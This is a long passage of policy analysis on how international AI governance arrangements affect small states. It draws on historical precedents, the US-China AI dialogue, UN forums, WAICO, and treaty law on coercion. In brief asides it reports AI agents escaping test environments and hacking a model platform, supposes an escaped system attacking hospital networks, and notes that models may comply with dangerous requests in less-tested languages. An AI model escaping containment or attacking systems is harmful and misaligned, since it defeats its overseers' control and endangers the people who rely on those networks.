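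A condominium would be designed to remove that obstacle. Its members would promise not to supply a state that the others had cut off, and its inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The treaty would therefore turn a possible coalition into an organised one, so the founders could not use Thomas Simpson's objection to claim that their agreement changes nothing. The objection does show that the distinction is blurred, and that a small state might reasonably start to worry well before anyone signs a charter.

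### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, the great powers of Europe tried to manage the continent together, in an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia dominated the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, and France joined their regular consultations in 1818. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, the international lawyer Gerry Simpson (2004) treats Vienna as the start of "legalised hegemony", in which a small group of states holds special rights and duties that other states recognise, while the members of the group treat one another as rough equals.

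Hedley Bull gave the best-known defence of such management in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull thought that great powers contribute to international order by keeping a balance among themselves, controlling crises and limiting their wars, and that this also benefits other states. He thought they also contribute by using their dominance over weaker states, whether alone, by dividing the world into spheres of influence, or by acting jointly. But he knew that weaker states would resent a hierarchy, and thought that great powers could not openly state the full extent of their special position. By 1980 he was calling the United States and the Soviet Union "the great irresponsibles".

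Belgium benefited from the Concert. In 1815 the powers had joined it to the Netherlands as a barrier against France, and in August 1830 the Belgians revolted. The Dutch king asked the powers for help, and Russia's tsar was inclined to provide it. But France would not tolerate Russian or Prussian troops on its border, and Britain feared that France would take Belgium for itself. All of them could accept an independent and neutral Belgium. A conference in London recognised its independence in principle that December. When the Dutch invaded in August 1831, a French army drove them back, and in 1839 all five powers guaranteed Belgian neutrality.

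Belgium owed its independence partly to the great powers' suspicion of one another, but it had no vote on the terms. The London conference first offered it fairly generous borders, then replaced the offer with a worse one after the Dutch invasion, and Belgium eventually had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg.

The Free City of Cracow fared much worse. The Vienna settlement made it a tiny neutral republic under the joint protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia, the three states that had divided Poland. They promised that no armed force would enter it on any pretext. All three came to see the city as a refuge for Polish rebels, and they occupied it more than once. After an uprising in 1846, they agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France protested that this broke the Vienna settlement, but they were quarrelling over royal marriages in Spain and did nothing more.

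The two cases fit the arithmetic fairly well. The powers wanted different things in Belgium, so they would have struggled to agree on any arrangement that did not leave it independent. Cracow's three protectors wanted the same thing, so having three of them did not help the city. The written guarantee did not help either, because the city could not enforce it.

Two cases cannot show how often a concert is better than a hegemon, but Napoleon's rule offers some comparison. In 1810 he annexed Holland, which had been a kingdom under his brother, and he needed no other power's consent. Small states probably had more protection under the Concert, but they had it when the great powers disagreed. That is a weak basis for security if the powers' main aim is to reach agreement.

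### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, though they have not set up anything like joint rule over it. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report of a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing in September 2026, describes a first dialogue on AI between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The dialogue was part of trade talks in New York, where officials were also negotiating over tariffs. That setting would make it easy to trade AI concessions for tariff cuts, though nothing suggests that the two countries did so.

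China's president, Xi Jinping, then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) confirms both and puts the next round of the dialogue in November. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

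On 10 November, Bessent said he expected that in the next stage the US and China would share testing methods and have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump listed superintelligence among the areas for closer cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

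Bessent gave a fuller version the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Yang and Wang's account does not mention military AI, so the scope of any commitment is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. In the middle of the month, officials still described it as upcoming, and neither Bessent's later remarks nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a session. Washington and Beijing may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the next round, or they may have missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

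Neither the US nor China has announced any limit on the models it may train. García Herrero points out that Xi did not agree in September to slow AI development, and that Trump wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two powers are still competing hard, so a small state can turn from one to the other.

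Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Many observers had feared a repeat of the 1945 Yalta conference, which they associate with the division of Europe into Western and Soviet spheres. Sun warned in *Shenzhen Is Not Yalta* (2026) that the comparison could mislead, since the leaders at Yalta were wartime allies. The joint statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI. Beniamino Irdi writes in the German Marshall Fund's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen* (2026) that it "says practically nothing". Wählisch and Wolff likewise conclude in *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield* (2026) that the feared carve-up did not happen.

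One of the four points should still interest smaller states. The three leaders declared that the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction, and stressed state consent and the immunity of officials. None of the three countries belongs to the court, though more than a hundred others do. The statement does not legally bind the court's members, but it shows that great powers that disagree about a lot can unite against an institution that could judge their own officials. They might unite against an appeals body for AI in the same way.

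### The complaint that everyone else is absent

García Herrero says everyone outside Washington and Beijing has an "N-2 problem". Europe has detailed rules on testing models and reporting incidents, and the president of the European Commission endorsed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September. Eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. None of this visibly affected the September summit. García Herrero fears that the two powers will handle their own incidents bilaterally and each lead a club of followers, while Brussels regulates products that Europe does not make. Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the Shenzhen summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" and argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

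Countries absent from these talks lose a lot of influence, but their absence does not yet mean the two powers jointly dominate them. The dialogue gives neither power a new way to cut off a third country, and the incident channel at most obliges them to warn each other. The dependence that worries Rachman comes from each power's separate control of chips and models, and it would exist even if Trump and Xi had never met. This assessment would change if the dialogue began to produce joint rules on who may buy chips or train models.

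Supporters of the dialogue can also reply that two rivals may reduce a shared danger much faster than 193 UN members. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took about eight months to agree on a hotline. In July 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space in less than two weeks. A committee of eighteen nations had already spent more than a year discussing a ban without agreement. People everywhere benefited from the reduction in fallout, including those whose governments had no part in the talks.

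This is a strong argument for letting the most dangerous parties agree quickly on limits for themselves. Those three governments were giving up tests of their own, which required no power over anyone else. A deal in which the United States and China paused their own largest training runs would be similar. The argument is much weaker for a deal that restricts what other countries may build or buy, because those countries have had no chance to object.

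Agreements among many countries can sometimes be reached quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a government to warn any country, however small, that the radiation may physically affect. As far as the two governments have said, the American and Chinese incident channel does not require them to warn other countries. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and began breaking into hospital networks, China might hear about it from the United States hours before the countries whose hospitals were under attack did. The two powers could keep their direct line and still promise to pass such warnings on to the countries affected.

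## UN processes open to every state and smaller clubs since 2023

If the United States and China agreed to warn other countries about dangerous AI incidents, governments might settle the terms in one of two kinds of forum they have set up since 2023. Universal processes, mostly at the United Nations, admit every state on formally equal terms, while clubs choose their own members. Critics often complain that universal processes give small states a voice but no power, and that the clubs, which do have power, exclude outsiders from the discussion. A rule on incident warnings is a good test because the hypothetical state of three million people would badly want one but could not impose it on anyone.

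### What the United Nations has done

In March 2024 the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, an American draft on safe and trustworthy systems that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese draft, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote. They are recommendations, so governments and companies can ignore them without breaking any law. Still, the United States and China each wanted smaller states' support and sought it.

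In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published a count of which states had joined seven AI rule-making initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The seven members of the G7 had joined all seven, while 118 states, most of them in the developing world, had joined none. The count probably understates the gap in influence because it covers only membership, and a state can sign a declaration without having influenced its wording.

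World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month. It promised a new UN scientific panel on AI and a new global dialogue on AI, and the Assembly settled the details of both in August 2025. The panel has forty experts, who serve as individuals for three years. They assess evidence on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The Secretary-General proposes the members, but the Assembly appoints them.

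In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's first forty members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The US vote counted the same as any other state's in the Assembly, but under the US-China council that Scher and colleagues propose, a US objection alone would have been enough to block an appointment.

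The panel cannot make a company answer its questions, but it can publish its findings. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel used the opening of the Assembly in September to describe how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A health ministry with no AI testers of its own can learn from such an account without having to take the company's word for what happened.

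The other new process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments that companies and civil-society groups also attend. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes months of consultations on several continents, followed by a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. Two ambassadors from small countries, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired it and published an 18-page summary on 8 September, in which protecting children was a recurring theme.

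The great powers used the Geneva session to set out rival positions. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Washington argued heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. A chairs' summary commits neither of them to anything. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings. The Center thinks this will be hard, because the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum every state will accept.

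The small state could raise its warning rule in New York and then put a resolution to the General Assembly. The resolution might well pass, but it would not oblige the United States or China to warn anyone. The Security Council can impose binding duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

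### What the clubs have done

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by October had agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. One of its eleven points is that they should share information and report incidents, which is close to what the small state wants. But the code is voluntary, and the small state had no part in drafting it. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for other governments that supported the process, and 49 countries and regions took part from the start. They could endorse the code, but joining the group did not reopen the text for negotiation.

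The AI summits have had a less stable membership because each host decides whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China, Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda, signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and participants backed an international scientific report on those risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. About sixty countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027.

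A smaller group has done more technical work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Kenya was the only African member. In one joint exercise, the institutes tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. Testing in many languages matters for small states because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developers tested less. A country outside the network has to rely on members to include its language. The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, though they still work on testing.

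| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Main results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members, with one vote each | Recommendations, and appointments to UN bodies | Two AI resolutions in 2024; the Global Digital Compact; the panel and the Dialogue |
| UN Scientific Panel | Forty experts appointed by the Assembly | The content of its own reports | Scientific briefs, including one on escaped AI agents |
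| UN Global Dialogue | Every government, with companies and civil society | Nothing binding | The co-chairs' summary |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 and the EU; others may endorse the results | Voluntary guidance | Principles and a code of conduct |
| AI summits | Governments invited by the host | Voluntary declarations | Four declarations; company pledges; a scientific report |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Shared testing methods | Joint tests of models |

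### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China started, does not fit neatly into either group. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign its founding agreement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation and global AI governance. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project based in China, lists eight countries that joined soon afterwards. By November WAICO had 38 members, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

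Any state may join WAICO, but its membership so far is lopsided. Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa belong, but no G7 country does. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nevertheless spoke warmly of the organization at its launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

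WAICO's planned work is mostly practical. Members are to train staff, do joint research and match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. This could help the hypothetical small state adapt an open-weight model to its language and run it in its hospitals.

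A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. Neither the ministry nor SESEC gives the Council's voting rule or explains how WAICO will be funded, and SESEC describes its leadership and governance as still being finalised. If each of the 38 members had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the 13 African members on SESEC's list could block a proposal by voting together, because passing it would take 26 votes. A consensus rule would let any member, including China, block a proposal. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, China could well outvote everyone else. Even with equal votes, if China provided most of the funding, members might hesitate to vote against the government that funds their training programmes.

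WAICO may not yet legally exist. A state that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until it ratifies, and most treaties of this kind take effect only after several states have ratified. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running. The agreement had probably not entered into force by then, unless it needs only one ratification.

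The small state could ask the Council to adopt its warning rule. If China agreed, the members would have a promise from one of the two governments that matter most, which no UN resolution has given them. The promise would not cover incidents at American companies, and the published list of functions does not give the Council control over Chinese models or chips. China could stop a company from releasing its next model abroad without asking WAICO's members, just as the US Commerce Department acted without asking its allies in June 2026.

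WAICO could make a small state less dependent on American suppliers but more dependent on Chinese ones. Open-weight models would reduce both kinds of dependence. Harmonised standards could increase dependence on Chinese suppliers if they followed Chinese products closely, because those products would then cost more to replace. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities of their own.

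### Admission rules and purposes

China's critics might say that WAICO is open to every state because it requires so little of them. There is some evidence that bodies' admission rules and purposes are related. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft study from June 2026, classified fifteen AI governance bodies and texts by how they admit members and what they emphasise. The researchers measured emphasis by adding scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting scores for rights and safety. A positive total means a body leans towards sovereignty and development.

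The four bodies that require members to share certain values, including the G7 process and the network of safety institutes, scored between −1.5 and −1. The four open to any state scored between 0 and +2. The study also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between richer and poorer countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did. This helps explain why a government that mainly wants computers and trained staff might find WAICO more attractive than an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk.

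The pattern rests on very few cases, though. Two of the four open bodies are WAICO and the Chinese declaration of 2023 that preceded it. The others are UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which scored +1, and the UN's panel and Dialogue, which together scored 0. A statement by the BRICS countries, a closed group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, scored +2, the same as WAICO. So a club can also put development first, and a focus on safety may go with a test of values more than with small membership.

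The researchers chose the fifteen cases to represent the main blocs in a field of more than a hundred bodies. Nobody has yet checked whether a second team would give the same scores. The researchers scored WAICO on its proposed design, before anyone had signed the agreement. Their three predictions about it have been correct so far: its members are mostly developing countries, it has no test of values, and few of its members belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in both.

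For a state worried about domination, the biggest gap in the study is that it does not measure who controls each body. A body gets one point for having any voting rules, so a council run by two great powers alone would get the same point as an assembly with equal votes.

### Two attempts to go further

In September 2026 Finland and Norway tried to build support for something stronger than a forum. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The small state's warning rule would fit easily into such an institution.

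Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission backed the call at its launch, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some much smaller ones, such as Iceland and Moldova. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed, although they had joined WAICO two months earlier, so a country can evidently support both efforts. The United States and China did not sign at the launch, nor did Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea or Brazil.

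Without the two main frontier states, an institution could write standards but would struggle to verify what happens in the laboratories that matter most. The signatories might use their place in the chip supply chain to press for access, but that would require much more unity than signing a statement. The call leaves the institution's membership, voting and powers open, so it could become a universal agency or another club. It does ask that better oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

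Britain wants to work through the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

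The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It works by consensus, so Indonesia or South Africa could refuse to accept a text, which is more influence than either has over the US-China dialogue. An African state of three million people would have a small share in the African Union's seat, while a Caribbean state of that size would have no seat unless the host invited it as a guest. Even full members can be left out, as when President Trump announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami.

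The Manchester Compact might be the quickest way to an incident rule that both Washington and Beijing accept. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so either government could later ignore the compact. Also, about twenty members would have written principles that Britain wants to apply worldwide.

### What smaller states asked for in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier only five delegations had mentioned it. The speeches Jahangir and Hendrix collected suggest that smaller states do not share a single view.

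Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, objected to the way the rules are being made. She said that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This is close to Pettit's demand for a share in control. Someone who holds this view could accept strict limits on AI if Barbados had a real part in writing them. Barbados has at least gained a place in the UN's work, since it was chosen to host the scientific panel's second in-person meeting in November.

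Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, was more worried about who would control access afterwards. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A pause by the leading companies could preserve their lead if everyone else had to stay behind them.

Nigeria and India objected for different reasons. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Tinubu's statement, said that the country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and spoke of what AI could do for health care, education and farming. The complaint was that other governments were paying too much attention to risk. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them according to its own priorities. Nigeria might accept limits on frontier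 training that left useful applications alone. India might not, because it wants to build models as well as use them. (With 1.4 billion people and an AI industry of its own, India is hardly a typical smaller state.)

A treaty drafted in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, could therefore satisfy Barbados and still anger India. If the treaty banned every training run above a certain size, India would lose the option Jaishankar was defending, even though every government had a say. A club that offered cheap access to models might appeal to Nigeria while giving Barbados none of what Mottley asked for.

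Other leaders asked for different things. President Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for building AI skills and capacity. President Milei of Argentina opposed giving governments any power over AI innovation. These differences are the practical case for starting with a smaller group, since a universal process has to accommodate them all. They are also a good reason for that group not to assume it knows what the absent states would have wanted.

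### Voice without power, and power without voice

The complaint that UN forums open to every state have little power is largely right. The General Assembly could not have reversed the American order of June 2026. But small states have made real gains at the UN. They have chaired the UN Dialogue and helped create a scientific panel despite American opposition, and the panel can give evidence to governments that could not gather it themselves.

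The second half exaggerates the power of the existing clubs. No G7 code or summit declaration would have reversed that order either. The United States belongs to the G7 and helped to found the network of safety institutes, yet it refused to sign the Paris statement. The power lies mainly with particular governments and the companies under their jurisdiction, and they have handed very little of it to any international body. A small state that joined one of these clubs would gain useful information and contacts, and perhaps tests in its own language, but no say over whether its hospitals keep their model.

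The European Union's AI Act is a better example of a club whose rules affect outsiders who had no say in them. It allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover, and it applies to companies from anywhere that sell in the EU. Barbados had no vote on it. Still, the Act mostly burdens large American and Chinese companies, and Barbadian users may benefit if those companies make their models safer for everyone. Outsiders have much more to fear from a club that can license access or withhold chips, such as the agency and chip agreement Belfield proposes.

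The weaker clubs still matter because voluntary rules can become hard to refuse. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The group now has forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It reviews non-members and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which can make banks elsewhere reluctant to do business there. Non-members have some input through regional bodies, but the forty members take the final decisions. The Hiroshima code could become just as hard to refuse if, for example, the countries that make AI chips decided to sell only to buyers that follow it. A government that had stayed out of the drafting because the code was voluntary would then have had no say in a condition for buying chips.

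### Whether latecomers can change the rules

Defenders of clubs reply that a small group can start something that others later join and amend. The record on AI gives them some support. The Bletchley participants backed a shared scientific report in 2023, and less than two years later the UN set up a panel whose members every state could vote on. Newcomers also clearly affected the summits' agenda. Bletchley focused on the dangers of frontier models, while the New Delhi organisers put much more weight on development and access, though the people who most feared those dangers could fairly complain that they had lost their forum. The Hiroshima process is a weaker example, since the countries that joined later mostly signed up to what the G7 had already written.

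The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is an example of successful amendment. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. Any state could join, so it was not strictly a club, but rich countries had largely set its terms. China and India stayed out, arguing that poorer countries should not have to pay to replace chemicals that richer ones had used for decades. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover those costs, with extra money if the two countries joined. They also changed the voting rule so that tightening the controls required a majority among developing countries as well as among the rest. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

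Much smaller countries also benefited from the fund and the new voting rule. But China and India had won them because their growing use of the chemicals could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts if they had stayed out. A state of three million people that stayed out of an AI agreement would pose no such threat to its founders. It would need allies that the founders could not do without, or a founding text that already gave newcomers the same vote on amendments as the original members.

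## Whether consent to an unequal treaty makes the inequality legitimate

A government can refuse to join a treaty whose terms it dislikes. The founders of an AI regime could therefore argue that states joining later have no complaint about terms they accepted. If this defence works, it covers nearly everything a smaller state might object to, from unequal voting power to losing access to the AI model its hospitals use, as long as the treaty set out those terms in advance.

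### What counts as coercion in law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how states make, change and leave treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent, so nine governments could not oblige the hypothetical small state to admit inspectors by signing a treaty among themselves. They could still agree to stop selling it chips, because they would be regulating their own exports. If they had already promised it open trade under another treaty, that promise would still bind them under Article 30, although trade treaties often make exceptions for national security.

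Article 51 covers threats against the person who signs. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), written by the UN legal experts who prepared the Convention, gives the example of President Hácha of Czechoslovakia, whom German officials bullied in 1939 into signing away Bohemia and Moravia. Threatening to expose a negotiator's private life would count too.

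Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force against the other state in violation of the UN Charter. The Commission wanted such a treaty to be void from the start, even if the victim never challenged it, so that a state freed from the threat could decide as an equal whether to make a new one.

This rule could affect the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which would let member states attack even a state that had not joined if it was working towards superintelligence. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If a middle power signed because it feared an airstrike that met neither condition, its signature might well have no legal effect.

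Some members of the Commission wanted the article to cover economic pressure as well, such as a threat "to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission limited the article to force, which helped it answer jurists who feared that governments would invent claims of coercion to escape inconvenient treaties. The argument resumed when governments met in Vienna to settle the text. *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding, 2026) recounts that nineteen states proposed adding economic and political pressure, while Western states insisted on armed force alone. The proposal was withdrawn, and the conference adopted a separate declaration as a compromise.

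The declaration condemns pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" (United Nations, 1969), but it is non-binding, as an article in Just Security points out. A government that signed an AI treaty because it would otherwise lose its chips could not use the declaration to get out of the treaty.

Both sides in Vienna had reasonable worries. A rule against economic pressure would have put many trade agreements in doubt, since governments routinely threaten tariffs when they bargain. Without such a rule, a strong state can withhold trade to get some of what it once got through military force.

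### The Treaty of Nanking

China's 1842 treaty with Britain is an example of the kind of consent that critics object to. Britain had won the First Opium War, and Chinese officials signed the treaty on a British warship while the British fleet lay off Nanjing. The treaty gave Hong Kong to Britain, opened five ports to British merchants and made China pay 21 million silver dollars, partly for opium that a Chinese official had destroyed. It also limited China's freedom to set tariffs. A supplementary treaty in 1843 promised Britain any privilege that China later granted to another country.

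China consented in the sense that authorised officials signed and the emperor approved. Article 52 would make such a treaty void today, but the Commission made clear that the rule does not apply to treaties made when the law still permitted conquest.

The promise of equal privileges, known as a most-favoured-nation clause, was especially damaging. Ding explains that other Western powers also obtained it, so whatever one won from China went to all. China could not get better terms by making them compete. A small state would lose the same bargaining power if every supplier of frontier AI joined one licensing body. China did not recover control of its tariffs until about 1930, and Britain kept its own courts for its subjects in China until 1943.

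Ding sees a modern parallel in the trade agreements that the United States announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Both countries were to align with American policy towards China in return for relief from American tariffs. In the Malaysian agreement, a clause on border taxes stops either side from contesting the other's measures at the World Trade Organization. In the Cambodian version, only Cambodia gives up that right. Nobody threatened Cambodia with force, so a later Cambodian government would struggle to have the agreement declared void.

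### The case for respecting a state's choice

Voluntarists hold that a state's duties come from its own will, so others should respect its choices even when they look unwise. In a 1923 case on the use of the Kiel Canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to make binding commitments is an attribute of sovereignty.

Suppose a small state's cabinet studies an AI treaty that gives the country no vote, and decides to accept it in return for cheap models for its hospitals. If foreign critics persuade the treaty's founders to withdraw the offer because it is unequal, the hospitals get nothing. The critics would also be treating the cabinet as unable to judge its own country's interests, a kind of paternalism that former colonies have good reason to resent.

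Requiring consent also protects small states, because a government that can refuse for any reason does not have to convince a great power that its reason is good.

These are reasons for outsiders not to forbid the deal, but they don't show that the deal is fair. A tenant may be sensible to take the only flat in town at a ruinous rent, and a neighbour who tore up the lease would not be helping. But the tenant's signature doesn't prove that the rent is reasonable.

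### Powers that can go ahead alone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains how states can freely join arrangements that they wish did not exist. Suppose a small state gets 10 units of benefit from AI before several powers form a club whose members trade AI mainly with each other. The state would now get 4 units outside the club and 7 inside, so it joins, and ends up 3 units worse off than before the club existed. The founders never threatened the state, but they removed the option worth 10 by going ahead without it.

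Gruber argues in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) that Mexico and Canada entered the North American Free Trade Agreement in this way. Nobody bullied them, but both governments intensely disliked the arrangement. He says much the same of Italy and Britain in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999). He thinks they joined the European Monetary System only because France and Germany could have created it without them. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but rejected his explanation for why institutions have grown while states do less to balance against strong powers. A government's real preference is also hard to establish, since leaders may exaggerate their reluctance for voters at home.

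With these numbers, any offer above 4 would also have been enough, so the founders didn't need to offer 7. They could get a signature for even less by making exclusion harsher.

| Situation | Before the club | Outside the club | Offer inside | What the state does | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club adds to existing trade | 10 | 10 | 12 | Joins | +2 |
| Gruber's case | 10 | 4 | 7 | Joins | −3 |
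| Harsher exclusion | 10 | 1 | 2 | Joins | −8 |
| Outsiders keep most of their trade | 10 | 9 | 7 | Stays out | −1 |

A state that signs shows only that it prefers the offer to exclusion, and the worse exclusion is, the less we can infer about the terms from its signature.

In the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Today the small state might lose its hospital model and some software exports. If most goods and services come to depend on AI, the same rule could cover much of its economy. It could then be sensible for the state to accept very poor terms.

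Forethought would probably dispute that the state would have kept its 10 without the treaty. It argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have comparatively little control over the technology or its benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". If an American project would have left the state with 3, a treaty worth 7 is a great improvement. This is a good reply where nobody could have preserved the earlier situation, but it is weaker where the government that might go ahead alone is also the club's leading founder, because a government deserves little credit for protecting others from its own plans.

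### Offers and threats

The dispute over the 10 is partly about what to compare an offer with. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better off. He saw that "expected" could mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer when compared with an ordinary day, but a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

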